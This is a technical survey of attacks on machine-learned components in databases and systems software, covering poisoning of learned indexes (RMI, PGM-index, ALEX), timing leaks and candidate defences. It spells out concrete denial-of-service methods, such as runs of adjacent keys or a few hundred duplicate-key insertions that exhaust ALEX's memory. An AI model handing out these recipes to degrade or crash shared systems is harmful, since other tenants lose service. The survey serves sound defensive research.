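# Defending machine-learning components inside systems software against adversarial attack

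## Machine learning inside systems software, and how attackers reach it

A learned system is software that uses a trained model internally to run faster or use less memory, usually without changing the answers it gives. Databases use such models to guess where a record is stored or which way of executing a query will be fastest. Network software uses them to decide how fast to send data, and operating-system kernels use them to predict things such as whether a disk is about to respond slowly. The system's learned component is the model together with the code that trains and queries it.

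In more familiar uses of machine learning, such as spam filters and image classifiers, the user receives the model's prediction directly, so a wrong prediction is a wrong answer. In a learned system, the prediction is only a hint, which ordinary code checks or acts on before anything reaches the user. A database with a badly fitted model returns the same rows as one with a good model, but takes longer or needs more memory.

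Slowness becomes a security problem when the system has several tenants, meaning users or customers who share it and do not trust each other. If one tenant can make the model predict badly, the others have to wait longer. If the model has learned from every tenant's data, one tenant may also learn something about another from the model's behaviour.

Deployment so far is uneven. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) names two products that use the PGM-index, a learned index. They are Manticore Search, an open-source search engine, and Infinity, an open-source database. Machine learning has spread more slowly in query optimisers, the parts of a database that choose how to execute each query. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025), a review of industrial practice, finds their basic architecture largely unchanged after five decades. One reason it gives is that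 a method that makes the average query faster can be rejected because it makes a handful of queries slower. That concern is about accidental slowdowns, but an attacker would search for those slow queries deliberately.

### How a model can serve as an index

An index is a data structure used to find a record from its key. In a table of web-server logs sorted by time, the key might be the timestamp. A key's rank is its position in the sorted order, which gives the location of its record in the table.

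The classical index is the B-tree, which narrows down a record's rank in stages. In a tree of 100 million records whose nodes each split the range a hundred ways, the first node cuts the possible positions to 1 million, the second to 10,000, the third to 100, and the fourth finds the record. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) estimates that each node takes roughly 50 processor cycles, plus another 50 to 100 if the node is not already in the processor's cache.

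A B-tree does that work whatever the keys look like, even when little of it is needed. Kraska and colleagues give the example of one million consecutive integers starting at 1,000,000. Subtracting 999,999 from any key gives its position, so the key 1,000,009 is at position 10. For these keys, a straight line, which takes only two numbers to store, can replace the whole tree.

Real keys are less regular, but the idea carries over. The cumulative distribution function of a set of keys, written F, gives for any value k the fraction of keys that are less than or equal to k. If there are N keys, the estimated position p of a key k is

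$$p = F(k) \times N$$

*Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes* (2024) gives the same relation solved for the probability, Pr(X ≤ k) = Rank(k)/n, where X is a key drawn at random from the n stored keys. So any method that can fit a curve of rank against key, from linear regression to a neural network, can serve as an index.

The fit is never exact, but because the records are sorted, the software can compare the key at the predicted position with the key it is looking up and search outwards from there. The index can also bound the search in advance by running the model on every stored key when the index is built and recording the worst overestimate and the worst underestimate. If no prediction is off by more than 128 positions, a binary search of that window takes about nine comparisons, while a binary search of 200 million records takes about 28. The local search keeps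 the answers correct, but it takes longer when the prediction error is larger.

In this sense, a B-tree is also a model. It usually stores only some of the keys. According to *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (2020), a B-tree that stores every nth key is an approximate index with an error of at most n − 1. This bound holds for any set of keys, whereas the error of a fitted curve depends on the keys it was fitted to.

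Kraska and colleagues first tried a single small neural network on 200 million web-server log records. One prediction took about 80,000 nanoseconds, compared with about 300 for a B-tree lookup. Part of the problem was the overhead of TensorFlow, the general-purpose machine-learning library they used. The other part was that the curve of rank against key looks smooth overall but is jagged in detail, so a single model can easily predict a position to within a few thousand places, but its accuracy is hard to improve beyond that.

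Later designs divide the curve among many small models. In the recursive model index, from the same 2017 paper, each model selects a more specialised model in the next stage, until the last one predicts the position. Kraska and colleagues found that, on several real datasets, these indexes were up to 70% faster than B-trees tuned for the processor's cache and used about a tenth of the memory. The PGM-index is simpler. It covers the curve with the fewest straight-line segments that keep every prediction within a set error limit.

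### Two weaknesses that come with training

*Learned-Database Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses why a learned component can make a database easier to attack and offers a framework for finding the vulnerabilities it adds.

A model fitted for average performance gives up worst-case guarantees. A worst-case guarantee is a proven limit on time or memory that holds for every input, including hostile ones. The B+-tree, the B-tree variant that most databases use, guarantees that its memory grows in proportion to the number of keys and its lookup time with the logarithm of that number. A learned index is fast and small because keys in practice follow patterns, which an attacker's keys need not follow.

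Some learned indexes do have a performance guarantee. The PGM-index provably does no worse than a B+-tree, but Sato and colleagues point out that this is little comfort, because people install a PGM-index to do better than a B+-tree. When they added 10% more keys at random to a real dataset named Amzn, the PGM-index occupied 4.2 megabytes and answered queries in 0.81 microseconds, against 62.3 megabytes and 0.97 microseconds for the B+-tree. When they chose the extra keys to do damage, the PGM-index rose to 10.5 megabytes and 0.96 microseconds, while the B+-tree stayed at 62.3 megabytes and took 0.95 microseconds. The PGM-index was still about six times smaller, but it was no longer faster.

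The second weakness is that training leaks information about one user's data through another user's response times. Suppose two tenants keep their records in one table with one learned index. The index fits its lines to both tenants' keys, so its error at one tenant's key depends partly on where the other tenant's keys lie. The error determines the length of the local search, which affects the response time. Each tenant can therefore measure something that depends on the other's records, even without being able to read them. Schuster and colleagues compare the shared model to a processor cache, which has long leaked data between programs for much the same reason.

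Only part of this is due to machine learning. A lookup in a conventional B-tree also takes longer when other people's records have made the tree deeper, or when other people's requests have pushed its nodes out of the cache. Schuster and colleagues note that the attack surface of a learned system often differs only subtly from that of its conventional version. A fair assessment has to compare the two and count only the difference.

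### Five kinds of attack

An attacker can attack a learned component in at least five ways. The simplest uses adversarial inputs, which are requests crafted to make an already trained model predict badly. Against an index, these would be lookups for keys in a region where the fitted line is least accurate, so that every request requires a long search. Against a query optimiser, they would be queries for which the model reliably picks a slow plan.

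In a poisoning attack, which happens earlier, the attacker supplies data that the model will train on, so that it later performs badly for everybody. A tenant who may insert records into a shared table supplies training data with every insertion, and needs no special access. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms.

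In a timing leak, the attacker sends ordinary requests, times them, and infers something about other users' data or activity. Even a fast, well-fitted model can leak if its speed varies with data the attacker is not supposed to know.

Tampering means changing the learned component directly, either its stored parameters or the code that trains it. An ordinary tenant cannot do this through the database's normal interface. The attacker needs stolen write access, a compromised software supplier, or a way to corrupt memory.

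Side-channel attacks resemble timing leaks but bypass the system's interface. The attacker runs a program on the same hardware as the model and observes traces of the model's computation, such as which parts of the cache it accessed. These traces can reveal the model's inputs or parameters.

Schuster and colleagues applied their framework to a wide range of learned components that database researchers are exploring. They then built working exploits for three of the vulnerabilities it revealed. The exploits leaked past queries from a database, crashed an index by exhausting its memory, and revealed through timing how other users' keys were distributed. They conclude that adversarial machine learning is a universal threat to learned components in databases. The threat is more serious when tenants share a model, because one tenant can then harm another. If a single party supplies all the training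 data and sends all the requests, poisoning slows down only that party's own work, and a timing leak reveals only what it already knows.

Even a component that nobody shares can take its inputs from strangers. A program that decides how fast to send data may run on one company's server and serve that company alone, yet it reacts to delays on a network link that other people also use. Who shares the component and what a bad prediction costs both vary a good deal across systems software:

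| Learned component | What it predicts or chooses | Who typically shares it | Cost of a bad prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Rank of a key | Tenants with keys in the same table | A longer search or a larger index |
| Query optimiser | The fastest plan for a query | Users of the same database | A slow query |
| Cardinality estimator | How many rows a step of a query will produce | Users of the same database | A poor choice of plan |
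| Learned Bloom filter | Whether a key belongs to a set | Everyone who adds keys or looks them up | Needless lookups in slower storage |
| Network controller | How fast to send | Often nobody, though others share the link | Idle capacity or congestion |
| Kernel policy | For example, whether a disk read will be slow | Processes on the same machine | Delayed or wasted work |
| Branch predictor | Which instructions a program will run next | Programs on the same processor core | Discarded work |

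### What the attacker can and cannot see

In textbook adversarial machine learning, the attacker can choose the model's input and see its output. For example, someone attacking an image classifier over the internet submits a picture, receives a label and often a confidence score, alters the picture slightly and tries again. According to NIST, recent techniques of this kind typically need fewer than a thousand queries.

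A database tenant gets no such feedback. The tenant looks up a key and receives a record, but never sees the predicted rank. The tenant can still measure the response time, which also depends on network delay, the state of the cache and other tenants' activity. An attacker can average out that noise by repeating the measurement, but needs many requests to learn what a single confidence score would reveal.

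The attacker's control over the training data is also indirect. In the strongest form of textbook poisoning, the attacker writes both the training example and its label. An attacker who targets an index chooses a key, but the database computes the label, which is the key's rank among all the stored keys. An attacker who targets a query optimiser chooses a query, and the label is the time the query took to run. NIST calls poisoning without control of the labels "clean-label poisoning" and treats it as a restriction on the attacker. The restriction is weaker for indexes because, as Sato and colleagues note, an inserted key raises the rank of every larger key by one. A single insertion therefore changes the labels on other people's records, which few poisoners of image classifiers can do.

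Published experiments often give the attacker more knowledge and access than a real tenant would have. Sato and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every legitimate key and can plant new ones before the index is built. They defend this as the standard starting point because it separates the method's sensitivity from the details of any one installation. NIST similarly justifies assuming attackers with full knowledge because they test a system against the worst case. Both justifications are reasonable, but the resulting figures measure how far a structure can degrade, and a tenant with ordinary access may cause far less damage. The figures may also understate the risk, because an attack that nobody has yet optimised can look harmless. Schuster and colleagues argue that this indirection mostly hides the risk, and their three exploits suggest that it does not remove it.

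### The defences, and what they cost

Defenders of learned systems have one large advantage over defenders of image classifiers, which is that a conventional algorithm can also produce the right answer. The system can check the model's hint, limit how long it acts on it, or ignore it altogether. The proposed defences fall into six families:

- Input validation screens keys and queries before the model trains on them or responds to them. It works only if hostile inputs look different from honest ones.
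- Isolation gives each tenant a separate model, or separate training data, so that nobody's actions reach anyone else's predictions. The price is extra memory, and each model has less to learn from.
- Noise and keyed randomisation make the system's behaviour harder to read or to anticipate. Noise blurs what response times or trained parameters reveal, while keyed randomisation derives its random choices from a secret key, so that an attacker cannot predict how the system will treat a given input.
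- Worst-case guarantees put a proven ceiling on the damage, for example by redesigning the data structure so that no sequence of insertions can make it grow beyond a fixed multiple of its normal size.
- Robust training changes how the model learns. The best-known version, adversarial training, generates hostile inputs during training and teaches the model the correct response to them.
- Run-time monitoring attaches guardrails, which are checks on the learned component paired with an action to take when a check fails. The usual action is to switch to a fallback, a conventional algorithm that takes over when the system no longer trusts the model.

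Researchers have measured the attacks much more thoroughly than the defences. In the wider field, NIST describes a pattern in which researchers publish a defence, test it against weak attacks, and then see stronger attacks break it. It therefore asks for tests against attackers who know about the defence and design around it. For learned systems, an important case is the adaptive attacker, who chooses each request after seeing the responses to earlier ones. NIST also notes that adversarial training tends to reduce a model's accuracy, and that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers expect.

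For leaks there is at least a precise standard. Differential privacy is a property of a randomised algorithm M, such as a training procedure that adds noise. Take any two datasets x and y that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible outputs. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(y) \in S] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. An observer of the output therefore learns little about whether that record was included. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and with ε = 1 it is about 2.7. δ has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because otherwise an algorithm could publish a few records in full and still satisfy the definition.

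An old survey technique shows how this works. Each respondent to an embarrassing yes-or-no question secretly flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and let the second coin decide the answer. The probability of saying "yes" is 3/4 for someone whose true answer is "yes" and 1/4 for someone whose true answer is "no". The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. The researcher can't be sure of any one person's true answer, but can estimate the true proportion from the total.

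The definition protects one record in one run of the algorithm, but a shared system may retrain repeatedly and hold many records from each tenant. Privacy losses add up over repeated runs. A model that retrains every night with ε = 0.1 has a total ε of 3 after thirty nights, which allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 20. Losses also add up over records, so for a tenant with a thousand records, the guarantee for the whole collection in a single run has an ε of 100, which is practically no protection. An operator who wants to hide a tenant's entire activity has to define the "record" as everything belonging to that tenant, and then add far more noise.

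Private training by itself does not close a timing leak in a shared index. The privacy guarantee extends to anything computed from the model alone, including its predictions, but not to response times. Those depend on the local search from the predicted position to the true one, and the true position depends on the other tenants' actual keys.

Every defence should be judged by which attack it stops and how much of the model's benefit it removes. The second criterion matters more than usual here because that benefit is the only reason to have the model. Switching the model off stops every attack on it but removes all of the benefit. On the Amzn dataset, before any attack, the PGM-index was about 0.16 microseconds faster per lookup than the B+-tree. A defence that added 0.2 microseconds to each lookup would make the PGM-index slower than the B+-tree, leaving memory savings as the only reason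 to keep it.

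## Learned indexes built on poisoned keys: can bad keys be filtered out?

The simplest way to poison an index is to put hostile keys in the table before the database builds it. Many tables take records from people the operator does not know. Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020), in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*, published the first attack of this kind. Their examples include patients who contribute their own medical data, and security databases to which any user can submit signs of an intrusion. (Inserting keys into an index already in use is a different attack, which exploits the update code.)

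The obvious defence is to filter out poisoned keys before training. Whether this can work depends on how the index fits lines to the keys.

### Fixed number of lines or fixed accuracy

The usual recursive model index has two stages. The root is a small neural network, and below it are thousands of straight lines. Kornaropoulos and colleagues describe a version that cuts the sorted keys into blocks of equal size and fits one line to each block by least squares. If a block has n keys, and key kᵢ has rank rᵢ, the fit chooses the slope w and intercept b that minimise the mean squared error

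$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w k_i + b - r_i)^2$$

A lookup uses the root to select a line, then uses that line to predict the key's position. Kraska and colleagues reasoned that a simple model can narrow 100 million positions to about 10,000, and a second model can narrow those to about 100 because it handles only a small part of the data.

In the PGM-index, the operator first sets an error limit ε, for example 128 positions either way. The builder starts at the smallest key and adds keys in order to a segment for as long as a single line can predict all their positions within ε. When no line can, it starts a new segment. This single pass produces the fewest segments possible.

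The segments then need an index of their own. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* describes how the builder fits a new, much shorter set of segments to the keys at which the existing ones begin. The builder repeats this until a level has exactly one line, according to *Using Learned Indexes to Improve Time Series Indexing Performance* (2023). A lookup starts at that top line and works down, with a short search at each level. If the bottom level has m segments, memory grows in proportion to m, and lookup time with log m + log ε.

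Poisoning therefore makes the recursive model index's predictions less accurate, which lengthens searches but doesn't change the index's size. The PGM-index gets bigger instead, because it needs more segments to maintain its accuracy.

### One inserted key moves all the later ones

Adding a key to an index raises the rank of every larger key, whereas adding a bad data point in ordinary regression does not change the other points.

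Take the keys 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, with ranks 1 to 5. The line rank = key/10 fits them exactly. Now an attacker adds 11 and 12. The keys 20 to 50 all move up by two, while 10 stays where it was. The line with the smallest achievable maximum error is now rank = 0.15 × key + 0.35:

| Key | 10 | 11 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank before | 1 | – | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
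| Rank after | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Predicted rank | 1.85 | 2.00 | 2.15 | 3.35 | 4.85 | 6.35 | 7.85 |
| Error | +0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | −0.65 | −0.15 | +0.35 | +0.85 |

No line has a maximum error below 0.85. The best line's prediction is too high by 0.85 at 10 and 50 and too low by 0.85 at 12, so any change that reduces the error at one of these keys increases it at another. With a tolerance of 0.5, the index used to need only one segment. It now needs two, one for 10, 11 and 12 and another for 20 to 50.

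The choice of keys matters more than their number. Adding 60 and 70 instead would have left the fit perfect. Adding 11 alone would have raised the maximum error to about 0.44, still within the tolerance.

### Attacks on least-squares fits

Trying every unused integer to find the most damaging key is impractical. Kornaropoulos and colleagues observed that, within the gap between two neighbouring keys, a hostile key causes the largest error in the refitted line when it sits at one end of the gap. The attacker therefore has to test only the unused integers right beside existing keys. To place many keys, their algorithm finds the most damaging key, adds it, and repeats.

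An attacker targeting the full recursive model index also has to divide the poisoned keys among the lines. The algorithm starts with equal shares, then shifts keys towards the lines where they do the most harm. It caps each line at two or three times the average share, since an overfull block might reveal the attack.

The attack raised the mean squared error of the whole index by up to 300 times on synthetic keys, and that of individual lines by up to 3,000 times. On 5,300 real salaries from Miami-Dade County, it raised the whole index's error by 4 to 24 times. These figures exaggerate the attack's effect because the errors are squared. A 300-fold increase means the typical distance between a key's predicted and actual positions grows about 17-fold, which adds about four steps to a search that doubles its range at each step. Kornaropoulos and colleagues did not measure lookup times because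 the optimised code behind the original index was not public.

In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) proved that the most damaging single hostile key is always next to a legitimate one. They also showed that choosing the most damaging key at each step does not always produce the most damaging set. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, that method adds 12 and then 10, but 37 and 38 together do more damage. They derived an upper limit on the error that any set of hostile keys could cause. Across 3,000 test cases, the limit was on average only 3% above the error that the step-by-step method caused, so a better attack could add little more error.

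They timed lookups on a single line fitted to 1,000 keys and found that 20% hostile keys made them up to 1.6 times slower. Complete indexes have slowed less under this kind of attack. For their PGM-index study, the same researchers ran the Kornaropoulos attack on a recursive model index with hundreds of millions of keys, and lookups slowed by at most 4%. In *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, Jue (2026) tried a similar attack on ALEX, a learned index designed for frequent updates, with up to 100,000 keys. The largest slowdown was 3%, which was within the noise.

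### PGM-ATTACK

The PGM-index limits the maximum error, so the least-squares formulas do not apply. A hostile key in one segment can also move the boundaries of every later segment. Sato and colleagues developed their attack, PGM-ATTACK, in stages. They worked out how to maximise the error of one line, used that to make one segment cover as few legitimate keys as possible, and repeated the procedure from left to right across the table.

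The attack mainly works by placing a run of hostile keys directly beside a legitimate one. Within a segment, each rank must lie within ε of the line, so the permitted band is 2ε tall. A run of 2ε + 1 adjacent keys raises the rank by more than 2ε over almost no distance. A line steep enough to follow the run overshoots the next legitimate key, so the segment ends before that key. In the worked example, ε = 0.5, so the run has two keys, and the first segment covers only one legitimate key.

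With ε = 128, adding 10% hostile keys multiplied the number of segments by up to 120. The attacker needed 1 to 15 hours of computing to choose them. Adding the same number of random keys roughly doubled the segments on the worst-affected dataset and increased them by at most 30% on the others.

To estimate how much worse an attack could get, Sato and colleagues analysed a problem that is easier for the attacker. They fixed the slope of the lines in each part of the table in advance, which puts the index at a disadvantage, and let the attacker insert duplicate keys. Any upper limit on the damage in this problem also applies to the real one. The limit was never more than 1.92 times the damage PGM-ATTACK achieved, so the attack reaches at least 52% of the optimum in every case tested.

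The attack also works on indexes it was not designed for. It slowed the recursive model index by up to 1.4 times, far more than the attack designed for that index. On one dataset of evenly spread keys, it made ALEX 129 times larger when the poisoned keys were included in the initial build. Jue's negative result covers only lookup speed under one kind of hostile key, so it does not show that ALEX is safe from poisoning before the build.

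Keeping ε secret or lowering it gives only limited protection. On the Amzn dataset, an attacker who assumed ε was 32 when it was 128 multiplied the number of segments by 1.36 instead of 2.5, but on the YCSB dataset a wrong guess still multiplied it by at least 22. Lowering ε to 16 reduces the multiplier on YCSB to about 12, but the index then has about 70,000 segments before any attack, nearly as many as the attacked index has when ε is 128.

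### Checking keys before the build

A range check takes two comparisons per key and rejects anything outside the expected limits. It is worth having, but the published attacks are designed to pass it. They all place poisoned keys between the smallest and largest legitimate keys, because keys outside that range would be easy to remove.

Outlier checks detect isolated values, but the most damaging keys are right beside legitimate ones. If the table accepts duplicates, the attacker can even reuse the values of legitimate records. A web-server log may contain many requests with the same timestamp, so a malicious one could not be identified by its value. With duplicates allowed, PGM-ATTACK multiplied the number of segments by 2.7 on a real web log and by 36 on a synthetic dataset.

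A filter could instead look for long runs of consecutive keys, since a hundred consecutive integers would stand out in a sparse table. Sato and colleagues did not test such a filter, and an attacker could probably evade it by leaving small gaps. In the worked example, adding 11 and 13 instead of 11 and 12 still raises the maximum error to 0.775 and forces a second segment.

Counting keys does not help much either. Sato and colleagues found in their least-squares experiments that 4% extra keys could multiply the squared error by ten, and ordinary growth can easily add that many keys to a table.

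### Removing the keys that fit badly

If poisoned keys look normal individually, a defender can judge keys by their effect on the fit. TRIM, a defence developed for ordinary regression, fits a line, treats the points with the largest errors as poison, and fits again to the rest. Kornaropoulos and colleagues argue, without having tested it, that TRIM would fail on an index. It would be extremely slow because it would have to recalculate the ranks after every removal, and it would discard many legitimate keys along with the poisoned ones.

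The worked example supports the second objection. A least-squares line through the seven keys has its largest error at 10, a legitimate key. Deleting 10 lowers the rank of every other key by one, so the earlier errors no longer apply. After refitting, the largest error is at 11. A defender who deletes both keys removes one legitimate key and one poisoned key but keeps 12. The remaining keys fit a line well, so nothing indicates a mistake.

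Filtering is also harder for an index than for a spam filter, which can just leave a suspicious message out of its training data. If an index leaves out a suspicious key but the record stays in the table, the record still takes up a position and shifts every later record by one place. To undo the shift, the database has to refuse the record or store it elsewhere. Refusing it could lose an honest customer's data, and the time saved would be only a fraction of a microsecond.

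A more promising approach, which Sato and colleagues suggest but have not built, is to move suspicious or hard-to-fit keys out of the main index. Misjudging a key would then only slow the index somewhat, although lookups might have to check two structures, and an attacker could try to fill the second one.

### Fits that give less weight to bad keys

Robust regression keeps all the data but limits the influence of points far from the line. Huber regression does this by penalising large errors less steeply than least squares. RANSAC fits lines to small random samples and keeps the one that agrees with the most points. Both papers by Sato and colleagues argue that these methods do not suit indexes, because the hostile keys are not outliers. In the worked example, with a tolerance of 0.5, RANSAC could choose the line through 20, 30, 40 and 50. It would then accept 12 but reject 10 and 11, the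 same mistake trimming makes.

*Testing the Robustness of Learned Index Structures* (Bachfischer, Borovica-Gajic and Rubinstein, 2022) compared six ways of fitting a line to 1,000 synthetic keys poisoned with up to 20% hostile ones. Lookups slowed sharply with the least-squares line but stayed fairly stable with three of the others, including two designed around the logarithm of the error. The logarithm is a sensible choice because it roughly matches the time taken by a search that halves or doubles its range at each step. The more robust fits were not noticeably slower to query, and average lookups for all six methods took between 30 and 40 nanoseconds.

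This is the most encouraging result for any of these defences, but the evidence is limited. The experiment used a tiny dataset and an attack designed to damage least-squares fits, and it did not test keys chosen to damage the logarithmic fits. The result also does not directly apply to the PGM-index, which must keep every key's prediction error within ε and so cannot let a few keys fit badly.

Models more flexible than a line could fit the bumps the attacker creates. However, Kornaropoulos and colleagues point out that a line takes only two to four numbers to store, and that an index may have thousands of lines. Replacing each line with a larger model could use up the memory that the learned index was meant to save.

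Sato and colleagues also consider running the attack on one's own table and inserting the resulting keys as dummies before building the index. The index would then already have the extra segments, so a later attacker could add fewer. However, the operator would accept the damage from the start, even if no attack ever came.

### What screening costs at build time

An undefended index is quick to build because least squares has an exact formula and the PGM-index needs one pass over the keys for its bottom level. Trimming needs a new ranking and a new fit in every round, and RANSAC has to check many candidate lines against the data. Finding dummy keys with PGM-ATTACK would add hours. Kornaropoulos et al. and Sato et al. rejected these defences by argument without running them, so there are no measured build times to compare.

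False alarms are a separate problem, because legitimate data can be as irregular as poisoned data. With ε = 128, the YCSB dataset needs 663 segments for 200 million keys, while the Face dataset needs 256,000 for the same number of keys with no attacker involved. That is almost 390 times as many, a larger gap than the worst attack produced. An alarm set to a fixed number of segments could therefore never go off on one table without going off permanently on another.

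An operator could instead compare each table with its own past, but Jue notes that ordinary growth or a data migration can produce skewed keys that resemble an attack. For example, a company that opens an office in a new region may add a dense block of customer numbers overnight, and a filter that deletes or sets aside dense blocks would treat those keys as poison. Jue recommends running a control experiment with real keys before blaming an attacker.

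### The guarantee survives, but most of the speed advantage does not

Poisoning does not break the PGM-index's guarantees. Every prediction stays within ε of the key's true position. Sato and colleagues proved that each new key adds at most one segment for any ε of at least 0.5. If the key falls between two segments, it gets its own segment, and if it falls inside one, the builder splits that segment in two. Later segments move up by one.

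The advantage over the B+-tree is less certain, as the earlier figures for Amzn suggested. This table extends the comparison to six datasets, with 10% extra keys and ε set to 128. The "random" column gives the lookup time when the extra keys were random instead of chosen by an attacker.

| Dataset | Segments before | Segments after | PGM size (MB) | B+-tree size (MB) | PGM lookup, random (µs) | PGM lookup, hostile (µs) | B+-tree lookup, hostile (µs) |
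|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amzn | 268,000 | 670,000 | 10.5 | 62.3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Osmc | 668,000 | 1,000,000 | 15.7 | 62.3 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Face | 256,000 | 374,000 | 5.9 | 15.6 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| YCSB | 663 | 79,800 | 1.2 | 15.6 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Longitudes | 13,700 | 92,400 | 1.4 | 15.6 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Longlat | 58,100 | 138,000 | 2.2 | 15.6 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

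With random extra keys, the PGM-index was faster than the B+-tree on five of the six datasets. With hostile keys, it was faster on only two, by 0.02 microseconds or less, and about 10% slower on Osmc. This is compatible with the original proposal, *The PGM-index* (2019), whose guarantee covers the number of memory or disk blocks a lookup reads, not the time it takes.

Poisoning erodes the memory advantage much less. Even the 120-fold increase on YCSB only took the index from about 10 kilobytes to 1.2 megabytes, a thirteenth of the size of the B+-tree. The size of a PGM-index is roughly proportional to its number of segments, so scaling the measured sizes up to the upper limits on that number gives an estimate of the largest index that any 10% of extra keys could produce. On all six datasets, this estimate is still smaller than the B+-tree. The closest case is Face, at about 10.5 megabytes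 against 15.6. An operator who wants a learned index to save memory can therefore accept the risk of poisoning without a filter, but has less reason to accept it if the goal is speed.

The same kind of limit can be used to cap the number of new keys instead of screening them. In their least-squares work, Sato and colleagues propose that an operator decide how much error is acceptable, for example ten times the present level, and calculate how many new keys the table can take before any set of them could push the error past that level. With the two faster methods, calculating the limit for one line took at most 0.003 seconds, so checking 10,000 lines once would take about half a minute. Honest insertions also count toward the cap, because the limit applies to all new keys.

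## The ALEX index: rate limits, memory caps and worst-case guarantees

Most tables take new records while they are in use, so their indexes have to make room for new keys. *ALEX* (Ding, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) presents a learned index that accepts insertions at any time, but the code that makes room for them gives an attacker something new to exploit. A few hundred insertions can make ALEX use up all the memory of a large server.

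### How ALEX makes room

Inserting a key into a packed sorted array means moving every later key by one place. ALEX avoids most of this work by leaving gaps in its arrays. It is a tree whose leaves, called data nodes, each contain one such array and a linear model that predicts a key's slot. To insert a key, ALEX puts it in the predicted slot if that slot is free and the keys would stay in order. Otherwise it searches for the right place and, if that is taken, shifts keys towards the nearest gap.

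By default, a data node counts as full when keys occupy 80% of its slots. ALEX then usually copies the keys into a larger array that is 60% occupied. It also tracks how many search steps and shifts each node has needed. If a full node has needed over 50% more work than expected, ALEX estimates the work involved in retraining its line and in two kinds of split, and picks the option with the least.

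Inner nodes sit above the data nodes and direct each request to the right one. Each inner node has an array of pointers that cover equal shares of its key range, so a single calculation finds the right pointer. Where keys are sparse, several neighbouring pointers can lead to the same data node.

A sideways split cuts a data node's key range in half and creates a new data node for each half. If several pointers led to the old node, each new node gets half of them. If there was only one, ALEX doubles the parent's array by writing every pointer twice, so that each new node gets one. A downward split turns the data node into an inner node with two data nodes below it.

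Splits are rare in normal use. Ding and colleagues tested a workload of half lookups and half insertions. On Longitudes, a dataset of map longitudes, nodes filled up 26,455 times, and only 79 of those led to a split. On Longlat, a more irregular dataset that combines longitudes and latitudes, nodes filled up 118,704 times, and 2,383 of those, or about 2%, led to a split.

In a test labelled adversarial, where every new key was larger than all the existing ones, ALEX was up to 3.6 times as fast as a B+-tree. But ALEX has special code for keys above the current maximum, and that code does not help when an attacker inserts keys inside the existing range.

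### Doubling at the edge

Suppose an inner node covers the keys from 0 to 4 billion with four pointers, each to its own data node. The first data node covers the keys up to 1 billion, and its existing keys are widely spaced. An attacker inserts the keys 1 to 1,000.

1. The node's line fits widely spaced keys, so it predicts almost the same slot for all thousand new ones. They pile up in a solid run, and more and more insertions have to shift other keys.
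2. The node's cost rises until ALEX splits it at 500 million. The whole run goes to the left half.
3. Only one pointer led to the old node, so the parent's array doubles from four pointers to eight.
4. The left node still contains the whole run, and its line still fits badly. When its cost gets too high again, ALEX splits it at 250 million and doubles the array to 16 pointers.

If this continues, the array grows as follows:

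| Doublings | Pointers | Width of key range per pointer | Size of array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1,000,000,000 | 32 bytes |
| 1 | 8 | 500,000,000 | 64 bytes |
| 2 | 16 | 250,000,000 | 128 bytes |
| 10 | 4,096 | 976,563 | 32 KB |
| 19 | 2,097,152 | 1,907 | 16 MB |

Each pointer takes 8 bytes and the default limit for a node is 16 MB, so an array of four pointers can double 19 times. By then, about two million pointers lead to only 23 data nodes. The run is at the left edge of the range, so every midpoint falls to its right and no split divides it.

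The 16 MB limit applies to each node, not to the whole index. When the array reaches the limit, ALEX can split the data node downwards, and the doubling starts again in the new inner node. The attacker can also repeat the insertions elsewhere. About a thousand full arrays would fill 16 GB of memory.

The attack by Schuster and colleagues needs little knowledge of the table. The attacker samples 1,000 keys to estimate their distribution. The attacker then picks a random position in the range, inserts 10,000 consecutive keys just below it, and repeats this at other positions. ALEX's memory use grew exponentially, and the index crashed within seconds.

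### Crashing ALEX with copies of one key

*Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, by Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng, describes an attack that uses copies of a single key and works on any table that accepts duplicates. It is more reliable than an attack that uses a run of consecutive keys, because repeated halving may eventually divide such a run or leave a range in which a line fits it well. Halving cannot separate copies of a single key, since they all have the same value.

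In their example, a data node covering the keys from 10 to 20 contains 200 copies of the key 13. One more copy pushes the node's cost over the threshold ALEX treats as catastrophic, which forces a split. All 201 copies move into the half from 10 to 15, where the cost is just as high, so ALEX splits that node too. The copies move into the range from 12.5 to 15, then 12.5 to 13.75, and so on. No split can separate identical keys, so a single insertion sets off splits that continue until memory runs out.

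Yang and colleagues compared their attack with the one by Schuster and colleagues on the four datasets from the original ALEX tests, starting each index with 10 million keys. The table shows how many hostile insertions each attack needed to exhaust the memory:

| Dataset | Copies of one key, 64 GB | Copies of one key, 256 GB | Consecutive keys, 64 GB | Consecutive keys, 256 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
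| Longitudes | 423 | 472 | 63 million | No crash (244 GB used after 200 million) |
| Longlat | 428 | 437 | 2,069 | 2,069 |
| YCSB | 662 | 692 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Lognormal | 526 | 564 | No crash (5 GB used after 200 million) | No crash (5 GB used after 200 million) |

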